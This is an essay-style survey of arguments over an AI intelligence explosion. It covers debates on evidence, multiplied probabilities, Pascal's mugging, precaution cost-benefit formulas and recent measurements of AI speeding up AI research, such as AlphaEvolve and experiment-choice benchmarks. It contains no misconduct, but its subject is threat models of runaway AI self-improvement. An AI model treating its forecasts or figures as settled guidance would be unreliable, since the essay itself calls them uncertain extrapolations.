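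She was right about the future, but Sumpter sided with the neighbours, because a passing chariot is hardly any evidence for flying bombers and much better evidence that someone could build a wagon. He called a model nonsense if the available data give it very little support, even if it later turns out to be true. He said he didn't know whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

Häggström, who had invited Sumpter to write the piece for his blog, was also agnostic about whether an explosion would happen. He replied that scientists often study things they can't test directly. Nobody can yet observe the climate of 2100, but researchers can test the greenhouse effect and the other processes they use to calculate it. He thought people could study an intelligence explosion the same way, using data on computer hardware, the evolution of intelligence and human error, though he admitted the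 field was far less developed than climate science.

He also understood Sumpter to be arguing that an explosion must be very unlikely because it would be much harder to achieve than a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. He used his own running to show that this doesn't follow. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts. He put his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 99.5%, and his chance of finishing the full race, which is about 42 times as long, was still 97%.

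A large task can be nearly as likely to succeed as a small one if each stage is almost certain to succeed once the previous one is complete. In a race with 42 stages, a runner with a 99.9% chance of completing each stage has a 96% chance of finishing. With a 90% chance at each stage, the chance of finishing is about 1%. Häggström knew which case applied to him because he had run the race before, as Sumpter pointed out in his reply. Sumpter added that nobody knew whether a model of an intelligence explosion should start from bioengineering, Moore's law, or programs that play quiz games.

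When Häggström recommended Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the returns to intelligence, Sumpter complained that it contained little data and told him "the onus is on you to provide the data". Häggström accepted this, but said he had already given examples and asked what sort of data Sumpter meant. He added that no data conclusively showed an explosion to be possible and likely, which was why the question was still open. Sumpter replied that he wanted data that could support a model, and that the writers Häggström recommended had far too little for the amount of theory they built. He pointed out that Darwin had spent years collecting observations and talking to farmers about breeding.

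Sumpter's complaint was fairer in 2013 than it is now. Economists have since tried to measure the returns to AI research, and AI companies have begun to let outsiders study their progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports one such study with some suspicion. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even so, this is the sort of measurement Sumpter wanted, though it concerns a large laboratory and there is still almost nothing comparable for a short program.

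### Rutherford, Fermi and the inventions that never came

Proponents often remind critics that great physicists were wrong about nuclear energy. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from splitting atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, nine years before Enrico Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Fermi to take chain reactions seriously, and Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, by which he meant 10%. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

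Yudkowsky retells the story in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* and argues that Fermi's 10% was too low. Even if chain reactions were possible, no physicist in 1939 would have expected an experiment to have produced one already, so the lack of one was very weak evidence against them. And only an undiscovered physical fact could have made them impossible. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made up the number because he thought senior scientists ought to sound sceptical.

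That seems a little unfair to Fermi. A chain reaction needs each fission to release enough neutrons to cause at least one more, and nobody had measured how many it released when he gave his estimate. By the spring of 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that the number was more than one. His doubt was about a single number, which physicists could measure in a few weeks with equipment they already had. Researchers estimating the returns to AI research are in a much worse position, because their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and each of the main methods is open to dispute.

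Failed predictions are easier to forget. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft, but none flew on nuclear power. In 1958 British physicists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim within months. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. None of these failures showed that the technology was physically impossible. The aircraft were impractical, the ZETA team had misread its results, and Simon was wrong about the date.

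To learn anything from such cases, a historian would have to choose them by how they looked before anyone knew the outcome. A fair list for comparison with the intelligence explosion would contain proposals that known physics allowed, that had not worked even on a small scale, and that depended on some quantity nobody had measured. It would have to include forgotten proposals. It would also need a fixed deadline and a definition of success, because otherwise every failure could count as a success that hadn't arrived yet.

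With a list like that, the historian could work out how strongly an expert's dismissal counts against a proposal. Suppose experts had dismissed 90% of the proposals that failed and 50% of those that succeeded. Their dismissal of a new proposal that otherwise had a 10% chance of success should then lower that chance to about 6%. Rutherford's mistake shows only that experts sometimes dismiss proposals that succeed.

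Nobody seems to have made such a list for the intelligence explosion, and people can get almost any answer by choosing the comparison. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of roughly 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times that a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk of 100%. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis".

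Someone who dismissed every prediction of a world-changing technology would usually be right, but would also dismiss any that were true. *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's story about a security guard who finds that every noise he investigates is only the wind, and eventually stops checking. If he hears one noise a night and a burglar comes once in ten years, he is right more than 99.9% of the time, but the shop would be no worse off without him.

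### Uncertain, therefore safe?

Tyler Cowen, the economist whose case for deflecting asteroids Kruel had wanted SIAI to imitate, thinks arguing about these probabilities is mostly a mistake. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new. He wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions that AI will destroy humanity, and that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thought people who argue about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe destruction than a world that keeps working.

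Alexander accused him of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, or they might have died long ago. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everybody, but this wouldn't make the risk 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and if the risk could be calculated by counting them, thinking of another hundred harmless ones would halve it.

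Cowen's argument was better than that summary of it. He expected great upheaval and didn't promise that everything would be fine. He also supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it. He favored going ahead mainly because he thought the world was about to become much less stable whatever anyone did about AI, so people could not choose to keep things as they were. He also thought AI could help with other dangers to humanity, and that if America waited, China might build it first. Alexander barely answered this part, except to joke that American society is superbly designed to obstruct new things.

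But agnosticism supports less than Cowen wanted it to. If there are a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and thirty of them end in catastrophe, every scenario is unlikely but the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Cowen also predicted that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", though he had said nobody could forecast this. Some failures are predictable even when long-run effects aren't. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* pointed out that an engineer can tell a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

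Two months later, in the notes to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. He wanted evidence before governments act, and his argument doesn't depend on the risk being small.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty was that someone who is asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and has no idea what either word means, should answer 50%. But the rule's results depend on how the question is worded. Someone who answers 50% to whether bloxors are red, 50% to blue and 50% to green has given a total of 150%, although a bloxor can be only one colour. Alexander didn't use this rule to estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction. He said he reached that figure by thinking about the question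 for a long time, and he asked Cowen to give a number too.

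## How should an uncertain, extreme risk be weighed?

People who estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion usually break it into steps, guess the probability of each and multiply them. The result can depend more on how they divide up the steps than on what they know about AI.

### Kruel's five premises

Two years after asking SIAI for its probabilities, Kruel set out a formula of his own. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he argued that a hard takeoff requires five premises to hold together:

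1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating AGI.
5. People will develop AGI quickly, not gradually.

Kruel gave no figures. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Someone could therefore give every premise even odds and still consider a hard takeoff improbable.

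Kruel argued that something physics allows can still be far from feasible. Half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima bomb, he pointed out, but would take two billion years to produce. He also imagined sending 100 leading scientists and strategists back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would run out of ammunition, and their knowledge wouldn't help them build the industry needed to make more. A commenter replied that Spanish conquistadors had climbed a volcano to get sulphur for gunpowder, and that a mind running on a computer could plan for thousands of subjective years. Another answered that changes in the physical world would still take time. This is a serious difficulty for the short program, which is supposed to be fast only at thinking.

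The multiplication is less convincing, because Kruel's premises are not independent. Anything people can afford to build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Someone who gives economic feasibility an 80% chance has already allowed for physical and logical possibility. Multiplying that by 80% each for the default outcome and quick development gives 51%, not 33%. A hard takeoff could also happen without being the default outcome of creating AGI. Even if only one design in fifty led to one, it could happen if somebody built that design.

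### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1 in 64. After Trump had passed four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

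Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Silver's forecast as its main example of three common mistakes. First, forecasters often judge each stage by how the world looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of passing the fifth is higher too. Second, forecasters overlook other routes to the same result. Third, most people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 80% each give an overall probability of about 11%, and twenty give about 1%.

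Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who doubted SIAI's case, had made a similar point in a 2011 interview. Kruel quotes him in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* as saying that people can rephrase any prediction as an endless list of conditions.

The multiplication itself is sound if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

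Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them.) Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before building his model he had decided how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up. He still thinks that listing stages helps people notice how a plan could fail. In a discussion under Kaufman's Facebook post, a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. One surprising election and one disputed estimate are not enough to show that the method usually fails.

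### Six steps against a critic

Proponents have used the same device. In the 2009 EURISKO discussion, the commenter who put rwallace's fear of losing vital software at about 1 in 50,000 multiplied these six guesses:

| Claim | Commenter's guess |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 50% |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 90% |
| Human-level AI is neither dangerous nor possible in the near future | 90% |
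| Somebody working on such AI is crucial to the breakthroughs | 10% |
| Worries about unfriendly AI put that person off | 1% |
| Humanity has only a short time left to make the breakthroughs | 5% |

The commenter called these guesses generous, but the calculation has some of the faults that Yudkowsky later described. If strong self-improvement is impossible, AI in the near future is less likely to be dangerous, so the two 90% claims overlap. Counting them as one would raise the total only slightly. It matters more that the calculation considers only one route, in which one crucial person gives up. Suppose instead that the breakthroughs needed every one of fifty people, and that each had an independent 1% chance of being put off. The chance of losing at least one would be about 39%, and the total would rise to about 1 in 1,250.

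### Several routes

SIAI's supporters often argued that an intelligence explosion could happen in more than one way. Kruel quotes a draft in which Muehlhauser compared it to the evolution of eyes, which can happen "through many different paths". If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^3, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one succeeds.

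Kruel objected that the routes share hidden requirements. Mary might go to the supermarket for food, a drink or a coffee machine, but in every case she needs money and the shop has to be open. Suppose that all three routes to an explosion require high returns to research, that the chance of high returns is 20%, and that if returns are high, each route has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 17.5%, compared with 27% if the routes were fully independent. Adding more routes with the same requirement could not raise it above 20%.

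Listing many routes to an outcome can also exaggerate its risk, just as listing many stages can understate it. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%, but if the true figure for each is 3%, it is only 26%. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* adds that people rarely do this calculation and instead just say that there are many ways for the thing to happen, leaving the listener to imagine a large number.

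This argument does little to support the short-program thesis anyway, because a short program is only one possible route to an intelligence explosion. An explosion in a large laboratory would not support the thesis.

### What could a reasonable person believe?

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, works out a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He divides the Singularity into three events, each of which requires the one before. For each event, he gives a wide range that a reasonable person might hold and a narrower one for moderates.

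| Event | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| People build human-level AI within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| If so, it rapidly and repeatedly improves itself | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| If so, it transforms the world beyond recognition | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen avoided extreme probabilities because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nielsen thought that anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance was claiming an insight into human thought that nobody had.

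A reader pointed out that the range depends on how many steps Nielsen chose. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of its two parts must multiply to the probability of the whole. That is true for someone who already has a probability for the whole step. But Nielsen had derived his ranges from a general reluctance to assign probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the reader applied the same reluctance to each half. Splitting the last event into two parts and allowing 20% to 90% for each changes the widest range to 0.04% to 66%.

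Another reader worried that this method would give a sizable probability to any claim nobody knows much about, such as a teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit around Saturn. It would have had to travel on one of the few spacecraft that have gone there, and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. People can therefore justify giving a claim a very low probability when they know enough about what would have to happen for it to be true.

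In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel doubted that the chance of an explosion was clearly above 1%, roughly the bottom of Nielsen's moderate range. He reasoned that real novelty depends heavily on luck, and that intelligence may not be much better than evolution at finding things nobody knows to look for.

Nielsen's figures cover any human-level AI, so they provide little information about a short program. They also depend partly on doubts about whether human-level AI will arrive at all. Someone who now considers its arrival certain would get a range of 2% to 81%, and all the remaining uncertainty would be about what happens afterwards.

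### Pascal's mugging

Even a 1% risk of human extinction seems worth a lot of effort to prevent, but the same reasoning can go badly wrong when the probabilities are much smaller. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In 2007, Yudkowsky invented a version with finite stakes, called Pascal's mugging, as an example of reasoning he thought mistaken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later rewrote it as a short dialogue.

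Branwen explains the problem in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger asks how likely he is to keep a promise, and his victim says 1 in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 today and promises to repay $100 quadrillion tomorrow. The expected payment is $100, so someone who always maximises expected value hands over $20 every time the mugger asks. The trick works because the mugger hears the probability before he names the reward, and can always name one large enough.

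Branwen considers several ways out, and each has a cost:

- The victim could put an upper limit on how much any outcome is worth. But an immortal being that reached its limit would have no reason to do anything more.
- Hanson suggested that the probability should shrink as the number of people affected grows, because very few people are ever in a position to affect so many others. But if the chance of affecting X people starts at 1 in X, people should have begun by thinking it almost impossible to do anything about global warming.
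- The victim could treat very small probabilities as zero. Branwen's example is someone who ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on any number except 20, which costs him a fortune. He accepts every time, and after twenty rolls he has a 64% chance of having lost the fortune.

Some people use "Pascal's mugging" for any unlikely event with enormous consequences. The most popular reply to Kruel's post *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?* (writing as XiXiDu, 2014) was that this broad use misses the point. The distinction is useful because a mugger can threaten more harm to make up for people's doubts, whereas the damage from an asteroid doesn't depend on how likely people think it is to arrive.

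### Szabo's "Pascal's scams"

Szabo had denied that sceptics must debunk every half-plausible catastrophe, and he gave fuller reasons in a 2012 post on "Pascal's scams". This was his term for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences. He argues that in real life a low probability estimate almost always comes from poor evidence. A lottery is different because its odds are known, and he accepts that a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion is worth nearly $1 million to someone who doesn't mind risk. The investment blog post *Probability* (2013) reproduces his argument.

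He saw three problems with such estimates. People with poor evidence can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and at 1 in a billion the same prize is worth only $1. They also know little about the consequences, so their efforts to prevent a disaster might help cause it. And the believers usually can't propose an affordable test that would greatly lower their estimate, so the evidence stays poor.

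These are good reasons to distrust the exact number, but they don't always justify ignoring the risk. Suppose someone estimates a danger at 1 in 1,000 but thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. The average of those two is about 5%, fifty times the original estimate. Someone this uncertain has a strong reason to look for better evidence, if there is a practical way to get it.

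### Did proponents rely on tiny probabilities?

Yudkowsky denied that his case was a Pascal's wager. He argued in a 2009 post, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, that a large payoff doesn't make an outcome improbable. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that people who build their lives around a 1-in-10,000 chance of an enormous reward will nearly always fail. He thought that if one project has only a tiny chance of saving the world, there should be another with a better chance.

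*PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* examines figures from a proponent's recorded talk. The speaker multiplied four probabilities: 80% that people eventually build AI, 80% that AI without safeguards would kill everyone, 40% that people manage to add safeguards, and 30% that current work is the reason they manage. The product is between 7% and 8%. Yudkowsky said a chance like that is an ordinary reason to act, and compared it to founding an internet company. But he found both 80% figures suspiciously middling, as if chosen to sound reasonable.

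A critic in the same discussion disputed the 30%. For the result to apply to a donation, the donor would need to believe there was a 30% chance that humanity would survive with SIAI and die without it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the total falls from over 7% to about 1 in 4,000. Most of the disagreement was therefore about SIAI's importance, on which the donor had very little evidence.

Yudkowsky was right that a small effect per dollar is not enough to make something a Pascal's wager. If a $100 million programme would raise humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points, a $1,000 donation would raise it by only 1 in 2 million on average. The programme would still be a good investment, because its total effect on the chance of survival is not small.

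Some of SIAI's supporters did use the argument that Yudkowsky rejected. Karnofsky said people had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make SIAI worth funding, and he refused to accept this. In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a critic added that people who lack information tend to estimate nearly even odds, so calling a risk "quite probable" may only reflect ignorance. Because of this tendency, whoever words a claim can influence how likely it looks. Presenting a strange claim whole makes it look likelier than it should, while dividing it into ten steps makes it look less likely.

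*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal 1986 launch even though they had no large trials from which to calculate the risk. People who must choose have to use whatever rough estimates they have. But the disaster estimates concern AI in general, and applying them to a short program would require further evidence.

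### The chance that an argument is wrong

A critic who offers a tiny probability faces a different difficulty. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has found the probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

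P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the estimated risk is one in a billion, but the argument behind that estimate has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. That is 10,000 times the original estimate, so the total is about one in 100,000 and the original estimate hardly affects it.

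A 1% chance of a flaw is a reasonable estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculations. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

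They applied this to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on such experiments, reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. When the calculated probability is that small, the chance of an error in the argument matters far more.

McDermott's theorem about extendible methods is an example of a flawed model. The mathematics may be correct, but it concerns a kind of improvement that an explosion doesn't need. Someone who accepts a different proof that an explosion is impossible should allow for a similar mistake. If they think the proof has a 10% chance of being flawed, and would put the chance of an explosion at 5% without it, the probability is 0.5% rather than zero.

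The same correction applies to proponents. If an argument implies a 99% chance of disaster, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is only 5% if it is, the overall risk is about 71%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what a person would believe without it, whichever side made the argument.

Further arguments can reduce the problem. If there are two independent arguments against the one-in-a-billion disaster, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total risk then falls to about one in 10 million. But arguments that share an assumption can all be flawed for the same reason, and many arguments against an intelligence explosion assume diminishing returns to research.

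People can accept this reasoning without taking every imaginable danger seriously. The weight a danger deserves depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument against it failed, and a critic can reasonably set that probability very low when there is no other reason to expect it. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt always remains, and that people can tolerate it when it is small enough compared with the stakes.

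### When is a precaution worth taking?

Even a good estimate of the risk would not be enough to decide what to do. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

p × q × H > C + B + D

Here p is the probability of the disaster, q is the share of that risk the precaution removes, and H is the harm the disaster would cause. On the other side, C is the direct cost of the precaution, B is the benefit people give up, and D is the harm from other dangers that continue during the delay.

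Suppose there is a 1% risk that AI kills all eight billion people, and a five-year delay would remove a tenth of that risk. The delay would then save eight million lives on average. If AI would have saved a million lives a year through better medicine, the delay would also lose five million lives, so it would be worth it. If the delay removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would save four million lives on average and wouldn't be worth it. So people who agree that the risk is 1% can still disagree about the delay if they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk.

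Including future generations makes H so large that almost any precaution seems worthwhile, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. But other threats to human survival would also prevent those generations from existing, so D grows too. The question is then whether the delay raises or lowers humanity's overall chance of survival.

Kruel saw that q can matter more than p. He imagined one danger with a 70% chance of killing everyone and another with a 10% chance. If people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the first and a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the second, effort spent on the second does about 140 times as much good. A precaution can also have a negative q. Kruel worried that SIAI's research might make AGI easier to build, or that somebody might steal its results.

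If a 1% risk is spread evenly over twenty years, spending one year gathering evidence carries a risk of about 0.05%. Waiting may be worth that risk if the precaution is expensive and will still work later. But with a hard takeoff, there might be no time to act after the first signs.

This seems to favour acting early against a short program, but only if early action would reduce the risk. Because nobody knows who might write the program, most precautions would have a q close to zero, and restricting ordinary computers would have an enormous C. Large laboratories are easier to find and inspect, so a government could consider both dangers equally likely and still have good reason to act only on the laboratories.

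## What has AI's work on AI shown so far?

By January 2026, AI had become an integral part of research at the leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on automating that research. There is now some evidence about what happens when AI helps build better AI. In a fast loop, progress would accelerate. In a gradual one, researchers would become more productive without setting off runaway progress, and in a fading one, each round would add less than the last. These are hard to tell apart early on, especially since the companies have also been buying chips and hiring staff, which can speed up progress too.

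What critics expected of AI in mathematics is easier to compare with the record.

### From Fermat to Riemann

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel doubted that AI would improve itself quickly, partly because Fermat's Last Theorem took almost four centuries to prove. The theorem states only that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2, but the proof runs to more than a hundred pages. Kruel suggested that if such a simple statement took that long to prove, people should expect far more trouble with an AI that could make itself clever enough to prove such theorems and many that no human could.

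On 20 November 2026, fourteen years after Kruel's post, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it.

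The proof shows that a problem that took people a long time need not take machines a long time. Even the shorter version of the proof is far too long for Hutter's M to find in practice by blind search.

But it was Anthropic, not Claude itself, that made Claude clever enough to do this, by training it at great expense on an enormous amount of human writing. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

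Kruel's better argument was that discovery needs experiments and feedback from the world. He imagined uploading a Babylonian mathematician to a supercomputer, and doubted that speed alone would lead the mathematician to modern science. The Riemann proof hardly tests this, because Claude started with much of what later mathematicians had published, and Lean can check a proof without any experiment. But finding out whether a new way of training a model works usually requires training one.

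No takeoff followed in the next fifteen days, either. That is weak evidence against a hard takeoff, which can take months, and proving a theorem doesn't change the system that proved it. It is a bigger problem for the thesis that a short program could set off an intelligence explosion, because if a program improves itself by mathematical reasoning, superhuman mathematical ability should bring rapid self-improvement. Claude can prove theorems about software, but nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would produce a better Claude.

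### Short code, large models

One reason is that very little of a language model's ability is in its code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program called nanoGPT that defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on eight chips. The code takes up about 30 kilobytes. The trained model's 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 250 megabytes, roughly 8,000 times as much as the code. Before training, the parameters are random and the model produces gibberish. The trained model has learned what it can do from about nine billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text.

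The 600 lines rely on a large software library, mostly for speed. In 2026 Karpathy published the complete algorithm in 200 lines that need no library.

Larger models widen the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company described in unusual detail in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take 440 days on a machine doing 10^18 operations a second.

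The short-program thesis was right that a compact algorithm can produce broad ability without anybody programming in the grammar, the chess openings or the chemistry, which many people would have doubted in 2010. But Kruel stated the premise he was attacking as "the fast computation of a simple algorithm is sufficient", and in modern practice it isn't, because the algorithm also needs a large part of civilisation's written records and a building full of chips.

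AlphaZero comes closest to being an exception, since it learned chess without any human games. But it still played 44 million games against itself on 5,000 specialised chips, and the rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator.

None of this proves that every algorithm must need so much data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1 trained on. Brains therefore seem to use a more efficient algorithm, although evolution prepared them to learn and children learn from much besides words. This gap is probably the best argument for still expecting a short program to set off an intelligence explosion, because the evidence from language models doesn't support that expectation.

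An AI can easily rewrite the short program, but finding out whether the new version is better takes a training run. In 2026, Karpathy left an AI agent to adjust the training code of a small language model for about two days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this experiment among the early examples of AI helping with AI research. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

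The 20 changes also worked on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had experimented on. This is relevant to Ho and Whitfill's question of whether discoveries from small experiments still work in large models, although both of Karpathy's models were tiny by current standards. The result shows that the loop can complete one round, but telling a gradual loop from a fading one would take several more rounds on the same code.

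### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had already closed a loop of this kind at full scale. In AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. Google applied it to several parts of its own infrastructure:

- AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.
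- It found a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces that fit on a chip. This made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.
- It sped up another routine, for the attention step in language models, by up to 32.5%.

Gemini was also the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so it helped speed up its own training. OpenAI's later lower bound on matrix multiplication doesn't limit this kind of gain, because the chip does the same multiplications, just arranged better.

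Speeding up the routine by 23% cut training time by only 1%. This implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. If every round cut training time by another 1%, Google would need 69 rounds to halve it, and DeepMind's researchers wrote that each round took months. The 0.7% saving in computing power is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size. But if Google's computing power grows by 50% a year, ordinary purchases add the same amount in about six days.

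These measurements are good in one respect, because Google could compare old and new code directly, without growth in chips or staff affecting the result. At best, they show a gradual loop. The easiest savings in a routine tend to come first, which suggests the loop would fade unless AlphaEvolve keeps finding new routines to improve. However, Google chose which results to announce, and the language models behind such systems have improved a great deal since.

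### Choosing the next experiment

Small savings in code matter less if AI can also choose which experiments to run. Ho and Whitfill's main doubt about an explosion was that AI researchers would run short of chips for experiments. An AI that chose better experiments would need to run fewer.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They wrote the problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate agent does all the coding, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

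Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts at each problem. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same conditions without AI advice. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

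By this measure, the loop looks fast. Ho and Whitfill use a formula in which research output depends on computing to the power 2/3, so making each experiment-hour worth 2.3 hours would raise output by 74%. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a published forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. The estimated probability that better experimental judgement alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, which seems right because the trend is less than a year old.

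Progress in the same runs looks much less dramatic if we ignore computing time and compare only the final results. By that measure, models have doubled their performance about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The two measures can diverge because research results usually improve slowly towards the end of a run. If an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that does 11% better at every stage reaches 1.0 after only 20 hours. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final result is only 11% better. The multiplier matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, while the improvement in the final result is more useful for judging whether AI will soon discover things that people can't.

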